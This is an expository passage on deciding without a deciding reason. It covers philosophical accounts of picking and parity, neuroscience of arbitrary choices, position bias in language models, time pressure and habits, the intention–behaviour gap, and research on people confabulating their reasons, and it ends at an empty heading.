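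*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) distinguishes four ways of deciding without a deciding reason: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. *On Fair Lotteries* (Stone, 2008) opens with an example of randomizing, in which James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to settle the order of their names on a paper about DNA. In remarks published under *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), Stone explains that when he makes a judgement call, he thinks there are good reasons for one option but can't say what they are. A lottery, by contrast, excludes all reasons, including those nobody has acknowledged.

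A manager who "just picks" between two equally qualified applicants may lean towards the one with his own accent. Tossing a coin avoids this bias and lets him say truthfully what settled the choice. If he just picks, he usually doesn't know what settled it, so he can't accurately explain why he chose one applicant over the other.

### When neither option is better and they are not equal

Few people would toss a coin between two careers, even if neither seemed better. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that such options are often not equally good. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, judging only by which tastes better to you now, and neither does. Whipped cream clearly improves the pie, but you may still find that the improved pie tastes no better than the sorbet. In that case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, because if they had been, the improved pie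 would taste better than the sorbet.

Chang uses taste because you are the authority on what tastes good to you, so it is hard to attribute the result to missing information. If the improvement is too slight to be sure of, she says, we can add more cream. Other philosophers, including Broome, think it may be indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that we could then settle every hard choice arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how we treat choices of career or spouse.

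Her own explanation is that the options are "on a par", meaning that they differ in value by some amount but neither is better. She thinks the fitting response is to choose the better option when there is one, to pick between equals, and to "plump" between options that can't be compared, which she regards as selecting outside rational agency. When options are on a par, she thinks a rational agent can commit herself to one and thereby give herself a reason for it. If that is right, a philosopher who says "this is the life I've committed to" may be giving a better explanation of why she stays in philosophy than of why she entered it. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) traces some of the difficulty instead to a reason to choose that may come from the choice itself and not from either option.

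Chang's test also helps with prediction. Someone who says "neither is better" might be facing a tie, which a penny off one price should settle, or a hard choice, which the same discount may not settle.

### The tied case against Davidson

Davidson's view that to intend an action is to judge unconditionally that it is better has difficulty explaining choices between equally good options. Ulatowski sets out Bratman's objection, in which a man can stop at one of two bookshops on his way, finds them equally attractive and knows he can't visit both. If "better" means "at least as desirable as the alternative", he judges this of both shops and so would intend to visit each, but those intentions don't fit together, as rational intentions must. If it means "strictly more desirable", he judges this of neither shop and so would intend to visit neither, yet he can plainly decide on the first shop and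 start looking for somewhere to park.

Ulatowski offers a reply on Davidson's behalf. Davidson said that an intention rests on everything the agent now believes and wants, which can include plans. If the man has already arranged to meet a friend at the first shop, going there is better. But this helps only once he has a plan, and the question was how he could form one when the shops were equally good. A defender might instead say that he finds some trivial reason to choose, such as a coin toss. But he would still have to pick which shop heads stands for, and people often choose between equal options without any such device. The objection to Davidson seems sound to me.

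Bratman's own theory avoids the difficulty because it treats an intention as a separate state that settles what to do. Ulatowski objects that settling on one shop doesn't show that it was the correct option, but a tie has no correct option. He also imagines Colleen, who plans to take a Pepsi from the left of two rows but finds three rows in the fridge, so her plan no longer settles what to do. But she only needed a plan to buy a Pepsi, and could pick a bottle when she got there.

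So the man can truthfully say both "I'm going to the first shop" and "it's no better than the second". His stated intention is a good guide to where he will go, but his judgement of the shops doesn't help predict it. If asked why he chose that shop over the other, he should say he had no reason.

### Brain activity before arbitrary and consequential decisions

Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand at a moment of their own choosing and to report when they had decided. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the top of the head, began before the reported decision. Libet concluded that the brain had already decided unconsciously. But nothing favoured one moment over another, so his participants were picking.

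*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the result extends to decisions that people make for reasons. Participants rated charitable causes, then saw them in pairs and pressed a left or right key. In "deliberate" blocks, the key chose which organisation would get $1,000. In "arbitrary" blocks, each organisation got $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both. Participants still liked some causes more than others in the arbitrary blocks, but the two key presses were equally good because they led to the same outcome.

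The 18 participants analysed took an average of 2.33 seconds to make deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds to make arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time (99% when the ratings were far apart and 83% when they were close). Their arbitrary choices matched 52% of the time, which is about chance. Stated preferences therefore predicted action very well, but only when the action affected something people cared about.

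Maoz and colleagues found a readiness potential before arbitrary decisions, but no reliable sign of one before deliberate decisions. Longer thinking time doesn't seem to explain the difference, which remained when they compared each person's faster deliberate decisions with the slower arbitrary ones. The evidence that the potential was completely absent before deliberate decisions is weaker. One statistical analysis was inconclusive, and another, with a different baseline, favoured absence by about three to one. They accept that a cautious reader might conclude only that the potential was much smaller.

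They explain the result with a model in which two running totals, one for each key, race to a threshold. In the standard form of such a model, each total *x* changes in a short time Δ*t* by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

where *I* is a steady push towards that option, *k* a leak, *c* the strength of the noise and ξ a random number. For easy deliberate decisions, the best-fitting pushes were 0.23 for the preferred cause and 0.06 for the other, with noise of 0.08. For easy arbitrary decisions they were 0.24 and 0.21, with noise of 0.22. Value decides the first race and noise largely decides the second.

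The model also suggests that the readiness potential comes from averaging random fluctuations. These drift up and down constantly, and a movement follows when one happens to reach the threshold. When researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, they see a gradual climb, even though nothing had been decided when it began. On this interpretation, Libet's signal isn't an unconscious decision even in arbitrary cases. The study didn't time people's awareness of deciding, so it doesn't show that conscious thought produces deliberate decisions. But it does give good grounds not to extend findings about picking to decisions that people make for reasons.

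### How a language model breaks a tie

Noise can settle a tie in a language model too. If only two labels are in the running, with scores of *z*₁ and *z*₂, the temperature rule for picking tokens gives the first a probability of

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/\tau}}$$

Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed utility plus some random noise. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen at any temperature above zero, and the software's random draw works like a coin toss.

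A model may score two equally good options differently, for example by giving a slightly higher score to whichever comes first or is labelled "A". If the first option gets a bonus of 1.39 points, the model chooses it 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% of the time at 0.5, and every time close to zero. Lowering the temperature makes the choice more consistent without giving the model a better reason for it.

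The same habit is harder to see when the options differ greatly in quality. An option that is better by 4 points is chosen over 99% of the time when it comes first and 93% when it comes second. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern in twelve models that chose between investments. The models respected clear advantages in return and risk. Moving an option within the menu could change the value they attached to it, but this affected their choices only when they were close to indifferent.

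Options are most clearly equal when a task gives no basis for comparing them. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models that can process images had to choose at random, and several kept selecting the same position, even among identical slips of paper. Models also make an arbitrary choice when they write a multiple-choice question and decide which letter to give the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models favoured A in most settings, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and nearly all used D too rarely. When the options had no letters, the models put the correct answer first more often, so labels and positions seem to have separate effects.

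Shopping agents also show order effects. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position could strongly affect how often agents selected it, all else being equal. The effects differed between models and persisted when agents received a plain ranked list without pictures.

When models judge texts or people, how often they choose the first option varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs with older models and found that this share ranged from 11%, for GPT-3.5 on film summaries, to 92%, for Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions. Where the data allowed a check, order decided about four items in ten. In *PerSo* (2026), which asked models to compare two persuaders, 12 of 15 models chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three favoured the second. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found no effect of option letters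 and an average advantage of only 2.1 percentage points for the first option, although order effects in one model, gpt-5-mini, reached 23.3 points on yes/no questions. In that study, 83% of model-question pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws, across both orders, so most were far from a tie.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias in larger models, and less in almost all models when they were prompted to think step by step. Those tests used exam questions, where more thought can lead a model to the right answer. A choice between two identical offers has no right answer, so the improvement may not carry over.

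### Two identical offers

In an invented example, suppliers X and Y offer a purchasing agent the same boxes at the same price, with the same delivery time. The agent handles the request 100 times with X listed first and 100 times with Y listed first, and it takes the first offer 80% of the time.

| | Orders from X | Orders from Y |
|---|---|---|
| X listed first | 80 | 20 |
| Y listed first | 20 | 80 |
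| Total | 100 | 100 |

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* against reading totals like these as indifference, because a habit of taking the first option also averages out to 50% when each product comes first equally often. Someone who knows the order of the list can predict 80% of the purchases, but knowing only the suppliers makes prediction no better than chance.

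Now suppose the agent orders from X and explains that X offers reliable delivery. That might explain why it ordered from one of the two instead of looking elsewhere, but not why it chose X over Y, since Y's delivery is equally reliable. The same goes for any other quality the agent cites in X's favour. An accurate answer to "why X and not Y?" would mention the list or chance, or say that nothing favoured either.

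If the agent writes the sentence about delivery before it places the order, the sentence could help produce the order, because the model generates each token from the text so far. But the agent would have praised Y's delivery just as readily if Y had come first, so delivery still gave X no advantage.

Real offers are seldom identical, but swapping their order is still informative. If the verdict reverses when the order does, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) treats the comparison as one the judge can't resolve. Buecheler and colleagues measure influences in money. They raise the price of a favoured product until the model chooses it only half the time, and take the premium at that point as the influence's value. When they tested single sentences of sales talk on otherwise matched products, six kinds each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the premiums that cancelled them ranged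 from 1.6% to 21.4%. So an influence worth very little to the model can still decide almost every choice when the options are nearly equal.

They also apply the method to list order. If an agent stops favouring the first offer only when it costs 3% more, being listed first is worth 3% of the price to that agent. When the agent buys a first-listed offer that is 1% cheaper and gives the price as its reason, the price did influence the choice, but the offer's position, which the agent doesn't mention, influenced it more.

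## What does lack of time do to the link between judgement and action?

A driver is a few metres from a traffic light when it turns amber, and he has about a second to brake or drive on. He may still be undecided when he reaches the line. He may decide to brake because he hasn't had time to notice the lorry close behind him. Or he may see that he ought to brake but already be pressing the accelerator out of habit, after years of driving through this junction on amber.

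While he dithers, he has no practical judgement that anyone could use to predict what he will do. If he overlooks the lorry, he does what he thinks best at that moment, although he would have judged differently with ten seconds to think. He acts against a judgement he has already formed only if his foot moves first. So when hurried people don't do what they said they would, we still need to find out which of these happened.

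### Why no deadline is completely safe

In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that no mechanism can be guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously.

Lamport's proof uses Buridan's donkey. The bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, the donkey starts at *x*, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is its position after *t* seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the donkey, like any physical mechanism, behaves continuously, which means that a tiny change in its starting point makes only a small change in its position at time *t*. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *A*ₜ(*x*) must therefore pass through every value in between. Some starting points then leave the donkey between the bales at time *t*, even if *t* is longer than the donkey takes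 to starve.

For a driver at a railway crossing, the time he reaches the stop sign corresponds to the starting point. He crosses ahead of the train if he arrives early enough and waits if he arrives late enough. By the same argument, some arrival times in between leave him on the track when the train comes. A policy of waiting when in doubt doesn't help, because he would still have to decide in time whether he was in doubt.

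Random disturbances change which starting points lead the donkey to starve, but they don't eliminate such points. People often argue that disturbances would break the deadlock, just as vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge. Lamport agrees that they would stop anyone from starving the donkey on purpose. But a vibration is as likely to keep a falling ball up as to knock a balanced one off. For any particular pattern of vibrations, the donkey's position still depends continuously on where it started, so the proof applies again.

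But long delays are rare, because very few starting points produce them. Lamport explains that in a well-designed circuit, the chance that no decision has been reached falls exponentially with time. If it halved every nanosecond, it would be about one in a billion after 30 nanoseconds. Computer designers therefore make the problem negligible by allowing a little extra time.

Lamport accepts that no experiment could confirm perfect continuity, and he thinks it is an open question whether this kind of indecision causes real accidents. In practice, he claims only that a decision will occasionally take much longer than expected. This happens when either option would be acceptable, so people are most at risk of missing a deadline when making those choices.

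### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists usually describe hurried choices with the drift-diffusion model. Like the race between two totals that Maoz and colleagues used, it treats deciding as the accumulation of noisy evidence, but it keeps a single total *x*, the evidence for the better option minus the evidence for the other. The total starts at zero and changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

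where *v* is the drift, or average strength of the evidence, *s* is the strength of the noise and *dW* is a random step. The person chooses the better option if *x* reaches +*a* and the worse one if it reaches −*a*. The error rate and the mean decision time are

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

Someone in a hurry can lower *a* and decide with less evidence. When *v* and *s* both equal 1, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.23 and raises errors from 12% to 27%. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* notes that researchers also apply the model to choices between things people value. In those choices, an error means choosing the option the person likes less, so hurry weakens the link between preference and choice even if no habit interferes.

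If the options are equally good, *v* is zero and the mean time is *a*²/*s*². This is finite, but individual decisions have no upper limit. With *a* and *s* equal to 1, the chance that a decision is still open at a fairly late time *t* is close to

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\,e^{-\pi^2 t/8}$$

which is 3% after 3 units of time, 0.3% after 5 and about six in a million after 10. The model therefore agrees with Lamport that long delays are always possible and very unlikely. Waiting achieves nothing in a tie, and *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* points out that someone with no evidence to go on should decide with little or no delay. But a person may need time to discover that the options are tied.

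Under a strict deadline, the choice is between no judgement and a worse one. Suppose *v* and *s* are again 1 and the deadline is at time 1.

| | Better option | Worse option | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds at ±1 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| Bounds at ±0.5 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |

The cautious person is undecided a quarter of the time. The hasty one nearly always decides, and is wrong three times as often.

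In this basic version, errors take as long on average as correct choices, which often isn't true of real people. According to *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making Can Be Reduced to a One-Dimensional Nonlinear Diffusion Equation*, letting the drift vary from trial to trial accounts for errors that are slower than correct choices. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* challenges the assumption that people change only their bounds when they hurry.

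### What hurried people fall back on

The psychologist Russell Fazio proposed the MODE model (Motivation and Opportunity as DEterminants) in 1990 to explain how attitudes lead to behaviour. Fazio and Olson explain in *The MODE model* that an attitude can automatically come to mind and affect how a person sees a situation. People can instead think about the details and correct their first reaction, but only if they care enough to make the effort and have the time and energy.

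Sanbonmatsu and Fazio tested the effect of time pressure in 1990 with descriptions of two department stores. One store was better overall but had the worse camera department. Participants were asked where they would buy a camera. They were more likely to choose the store with the better cameras if they had plenty of time and also expected to explain their choice in public. When they were hurried or did not expect to explain their choice, they leaned more towards the store they liked better overall. So a general attitude can predict behaviour better when people are short of time. The hurried participants seem to have made a worse judgement about where to buy a camera, but nothing suggests that they acted against it.

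A later study, *Sometimes it is not so bad to decide in a hurry* (Giger and Pochwatko, 2008), complicates this. It gave students in Poland and France a similar choice with a limit of 5, 9 or 15 seconds, or no limit. Answers from the 128 people analysed were scored from −2 (definitely the store that was better overall) to +2 (definitely the one with better cameras). The averages were −0.22 with 5 seconds, 0.63 with 9, 0.43 with 15 and −0.41 with no limit.

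The MODE model can explain why people with unlimited time did badly, since they had no strong reason to think hard. It doesn't explain why people with 9 or 15 seconds did better. Giger and Pochwatko suggest that moderate pressure makes people concentrate on the few facts that matter, perhaps unconsciously, though they didn't test whether it was conscious. Answers varied widely within every group, and Sanbonmatsu and Fazio got the opposite result when they used a 15-second limit to create time pressure. A deadline therefore doesn't necessarily make people rely on their general attitudes.

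Friese, Wänke and Plessner (2006), in *Implicit Consumer Preferences and Their Influence on Product Choice*, tested stated preferences more directly. They asked 92 people in Heidelberg whether they generally preferred branded or generic groceries. They also gave them an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words when, for example, branded products share a key with pleasant words. Someone who sorts faster with that pairing than with the reverse counts as implicitly preferring brands. Participants then chose a basket of branded or generic food to take home, with either unlimited time or 5 seconds. Among the 52 who had a clear preference on both measures, these were the choices that matched what they had said:

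| | Both measures agreed | The measures conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 14 of 17 (82%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 5 seconds | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Hurry made no difference to people whose two preferences agreed, so it didn't simply make choices random. But when the preferences conflicted, the stated one no longer predicted hurried choices well. Across both groups, stated preferences matched 85% of unhurried choices and 60% of hurried ones.

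The samples are very small. If two of the thirteen hurried people in the last group had chosen the other basket, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Small experiments on time pressure have misled researchers before. Two studies in 2012, with 72 people each, suggested that hurry makes people cheat more, but *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated one of them with 428 people and found no such effect.

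Friese and colleagues' results also don't show whether the hurried shoppers acted against a judgement. The shoppers had stated a general preference at most about 20 minutes earlier, and may not have had time to recall it when the baskets appeared.

### When a habit is faster

Experiments on habits are closer to the case of the driver whose foot moves first. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a study in which Hardwick and colleagues taught people which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while another stopped once they had learned the keys, after about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people had very little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more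 than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well.

People who slipped under pressure must have known the new rule, since they followed it when they had slightly longer. If asked beforehand which key was correct, they would presumably have given the right answer and then pressed the wrong key. But knowing the rule is different from judging, in a third of a second, that this stimulus calls for the other key. They may have pressed the usual key out of habit before making that judgement. If so, the slip isn't akrasia, because they didn't act against a judgement they had made about that stimulus.

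People can sometimes hold back a habit even when time is short. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people had 600 milliseconds for each key press and practised a repeating sequence over two days. Sometimes two targets appeared, and the practised key led either to the one with an 80% chance of reward or to the one with a 20% chance. Participants used the habit when it led to the better target and held it back when it led to the worse one.

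The effect also seems to depend on what people must do instead of the trained response. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days, then gave them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. Some had to switch to a different response, and others had to do nothing because the reward had lost its value. The two tests gave different results, so a finding about people pressing the wrong key may not apply to people trying not to press at all.

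### Limiting how long a language model reasons

Researchers can hurry a language model by restricting its chain of thought. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one method, budget forcing. When the reasoning exceeds a set number of tokens, the software inserts a marker to end it, and the model starts its answer. To prolong the reasoning, the software inserts the word "Wait". When the model was fine-tuned only on examples, it sometimes kept correcting itself after the marker until it ran out of tokens in mid-sentence, without giving a final answer.

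*Engagement Process* (2026) instead told versions of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, how many tokens they had for each mathematics problem. Training had rewarded one version for correct answers whether or not it kept to the budget. Given 1,000 tokens per problem but allowed to run over, it got 79% of the problems right, but only 28% within the budget. Another version, rewarded only for correct answers within the budget, got 73% right within it. A model's failure to keep to a token budget may therefore reflect its training more than how much reasoning the problem needs.

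When a situation changes while an agent is reasoning, even a sound judgement can come too late to guide its action. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), agents played games that continued while they reasoned. When the allowance per game step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of an agent that planned at length dropped from 0.92 to 0.05. The score of AgileThinker, an agent that combined planning with quick reactions, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. In one case, the game moved on while the planning agent was still reasoning about the first step, and the agent made a default move to the left.

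Training can also help. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trained a model to decide when to stop reasoning and move. Its performance held up as time pressure increased, while the comparison methods got worse. The experiment used one small model in two-dimensional games and measured time in tokens.

Having fewer tokens is like having less time because both leave a model fewer steps to work out what to do. But as *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, time and token use can differ when an agent uses tools. An agent that waits 30 seconds for a supplier's website to load uses 30 seconds without writing anything. An agent also can't pace itself if nobody tells it about its time limit, and telling it may not be enough. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), all the models wrote more in the harder and more urgent versions of a bomb game than in the easiest one, though several wrote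 less as time ran out.

Lamport's problem hardly arises for a language model itself. He notes that it doesn't normally affect the internal steps of a digital computer, whose inputs are discrete rather than continuous. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it always produces a next token, though it may run out of tokens before it names a choice.

It is less clear whether a hurried model acts on anything like a habit. If its reasoning is cut off, it might give the answer it would have given without reasoning. We can't tell from these experiments whether it does so against its own judgement, because they score whether the answer or move was good and don't compare it with what the model had concluded was best. Researchers have come closer to testing this in a grid world, where they compared the action a model favoured before reasoning with the one it favoured afterwards.

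## Do people do what they intend, and do they know why they acted?

Most intentions have to last longer than the few seconds people get in time-pressure experiments. Someone can sincerely decide on Sunday to go running on Wednesday and then not go. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap. They usually measure it by asking people how strongly they intend to do something and later checking whether they did it.

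*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour, based on ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. Intentions predicted behaviour better than attitudes, perceptions of risk or personality did. McDermott (2016) puts the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for at 28%, which is the square of the correlation. Asking people what they intend to do therefore helps predict their behaviour, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

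### What happens when researchers change intentions

A correlation between intention and behaviour doesn't show that the intention caused the behaviour. Suppose a woman who has run with a club every Wednesday for ten years intends to run this Wednesday, and does. Her intention predicts the run, but her habit and her friends at the club may have caused both the intention and the run. Her case is weak evidence about whether a neighbour would start running if someone persuaded him to form the same intention.

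*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collects 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. It measures effects with *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 and changed behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the control group but did more of the intended behaviour than 64%.

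Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that intentions control behaviour less than the correlational studies had suggested. Habits and circumstances like the runner's give us reason to expect this. But the two sets of figures are closer than they look. A correlation of 0.53 means that when two people's intentions differ by one standard deviation, their behaviour differs by 0.53 of a standard deviation on average. If intentions caused all of that difference, raising them by 0.66 should change behaviour by

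$$0.66 \times 0.53 \approx 0.35$$

which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The change in behaviour was modest partly because the change in intentions was modest too. This is only a rough check. The experiments and the correlational studies covered different behaviours, and a treatment can affect behaviour in other ways, for instance by teaching people a skill. Still, it would be a mistake to infer from the 0.36 that intentions hardly matter.

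The correlation is also the right figure for someone who only wants a forecast, such as the running club deciding how many people to expect.

### Which intentions fail

Sheeran and Webb report that the gap between intention and action comes mainly from "inclined abstainers", who intend to act and don't. Less of it comes from people who act without intending to. This suggests that "I won't" is often a more reliable forecast than "I will", at least for activities such as exercise, where doing nothing is enough to keep to "I won't". The same may not be true for a smoker who says she won't smoke.

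The best sign that someone will act on an intention is that it stays the same when researchers measure it twice. Stability seems to explain why other factors also help, such as expecting to regret not acting, or basing the intention on one's own view of the activity rather than on social pressure. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, add that strong intentions are more stable and harder for other people to change. These findings fit Bratman's view that an intention settles a question, which people don't normally reopen without good reason.

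Experience makes intentions better predictors of action, up to a point. Someone who has been running for a few months knows what it involves, so her intention to run is more stable than a beginner's. But once an activity becomes automatic, the usual time and place can trigger it whatever the person intends, so intentions again predict less well.

Seeing themselves as exercisers also makes people more likely to exercise as they intend. Telling others about an intention, however, can make people less likely to act on it. For example, if someone intends to write every day because she wants to be a writer, and the friends she tells notice this intention, she may already feel like a writer and write less.

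People also fail to do what they intend for reasons unrelated to how much they want to succeed. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity or neglect a necessary first step, such as buying condoms before a date. Many avoid checking their progress, perhaps because they would rather not know, although people who keep track are more likely to succeed.

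We can't infer how common akrasia is from a count of broken intentions, because the count includes people who forget to take a pill and people who change their minds about going to the gym.

### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a simple remedy. A goal intention states only what the person wants to achieve, such as "I'll leave the party early". An implementation intention, or if-then plan, also states when, where and how, such as "if it's half past eleven, I'll fetch my coat". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan links a situation to a response so strongly that the situation triggers the action. The guest no longer has to decide at the party whether to leave.

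Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found that planning when, where and how to act had an average effect of 0.65 on goal achievement across 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. A later analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action and on other features of the studies. The original estimate is near the top of that range, but even the smallest effect is useful for a plan that takes one sentence to write. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were already highly motivated.

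An if-then plan gives the guest no new reason to go home. If it still makes him more likely to leave, some of his earlier failures must have had a cause other than insincerity or seeing little value in leaving. Anyone predicting whether he will leave should therefore ask how he plans to do it as well as what he intends.

### Explaining a choice after making it

Suppose the guest does leave, and says he left because he was tired. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people arrive at such explanations by judging what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than by remembering how they decided, even though it may feel to them like looking inward.

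In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

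In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The experimenters hoped that one pair, "ocean–moon", would make students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the rate of the intended answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said they had probably had an effect, but these reports didn't match the real effects. Nobody reported an influence on some answers, while for another answer, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue had probably affected.

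The doubling also means that about half of the students who gave an intended answer after seeing its cue would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" could have been the true reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the experimenters changed.

People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. The experimenters had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The scene moved both groups equally, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. In a study of a teacher with a foreign accent, people even reversed cause and effect. Those who saw him behave coldly came to dislike his accent and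 appearance, then said that these had made them dislike him.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, but say they were bad at finding them. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence them, so their predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

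### Could an outsider have given the same answer?

People sometimes name the real cause of their actions. To test whether they found it by introspection, researchers can give observers only a description of the situation and ask them for the cause. If the observers name the same cause as often as the participants do, the participants' accuracy is no evidence that they have special access to their own minds.

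Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used this control in a study where women read a long file about an applicant for a post as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how a woman's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

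| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The numbers are correlations. Readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, and very inaccurate about the other three ratings. Observers' guesses about intelligence were just as accurate as the readers' reports, correlating at 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that a brilliant academic record makes people seem intelligent, so readers could have got this right without examining their own thinking. When the common belief about what affects a rating was wrong, readers and observers made much the same mistakes.

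Without the observers for comparison, the 0.94 would have looked like strong evidence of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a person's report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. A stated reason can be faithful even if the speaker guessed it. Such a guess may be good enough for a manager who wants to know why a clerk chose a supplier. But it will be wrong when something unusual influenced the clerk, which is when the manager most needs to know the real reason.

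When observers score 0.98, participants have almost no room to do better, so a tie can't show that participants lacked introspective access. The observer control is most informative when common sense gives the wrong answer, or when people differ so much that no general theory fits them all.

### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they usually couldn't tell which individuals had given a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify such individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs. After six of the choices, the experimenter laid the pictures face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six,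 he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps. The total across all conditions was at most 26%, including people who said only afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between similar faces were no harder to spot than swaps between dissimilar ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants had not simply been too embarrassed to mention the swap.

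Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For instance, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought had been cited often but had not led to a research programme.

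Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason that they didn't have when they chose, but it doesn't measure how often the reasons people give for their real choices are false. The researchers suggest that ordinary explanations may also be made up, because the false ones sound just like them, but a true explanation and a false one can sound alike. Some participants described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them, so they seem to have kept some memory of their real reason.

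People may also keep track of a choice by remembering what they did. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports later experiments in which people got the outcome they wanted through the wrong action and rejected it with great confidence. So a person who accepts the wrong face may still have had a preference. They may have accepted it because pointing at a card and receiving a card felt right, and nothing prompted them to check the face.

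### Objections to the experiments

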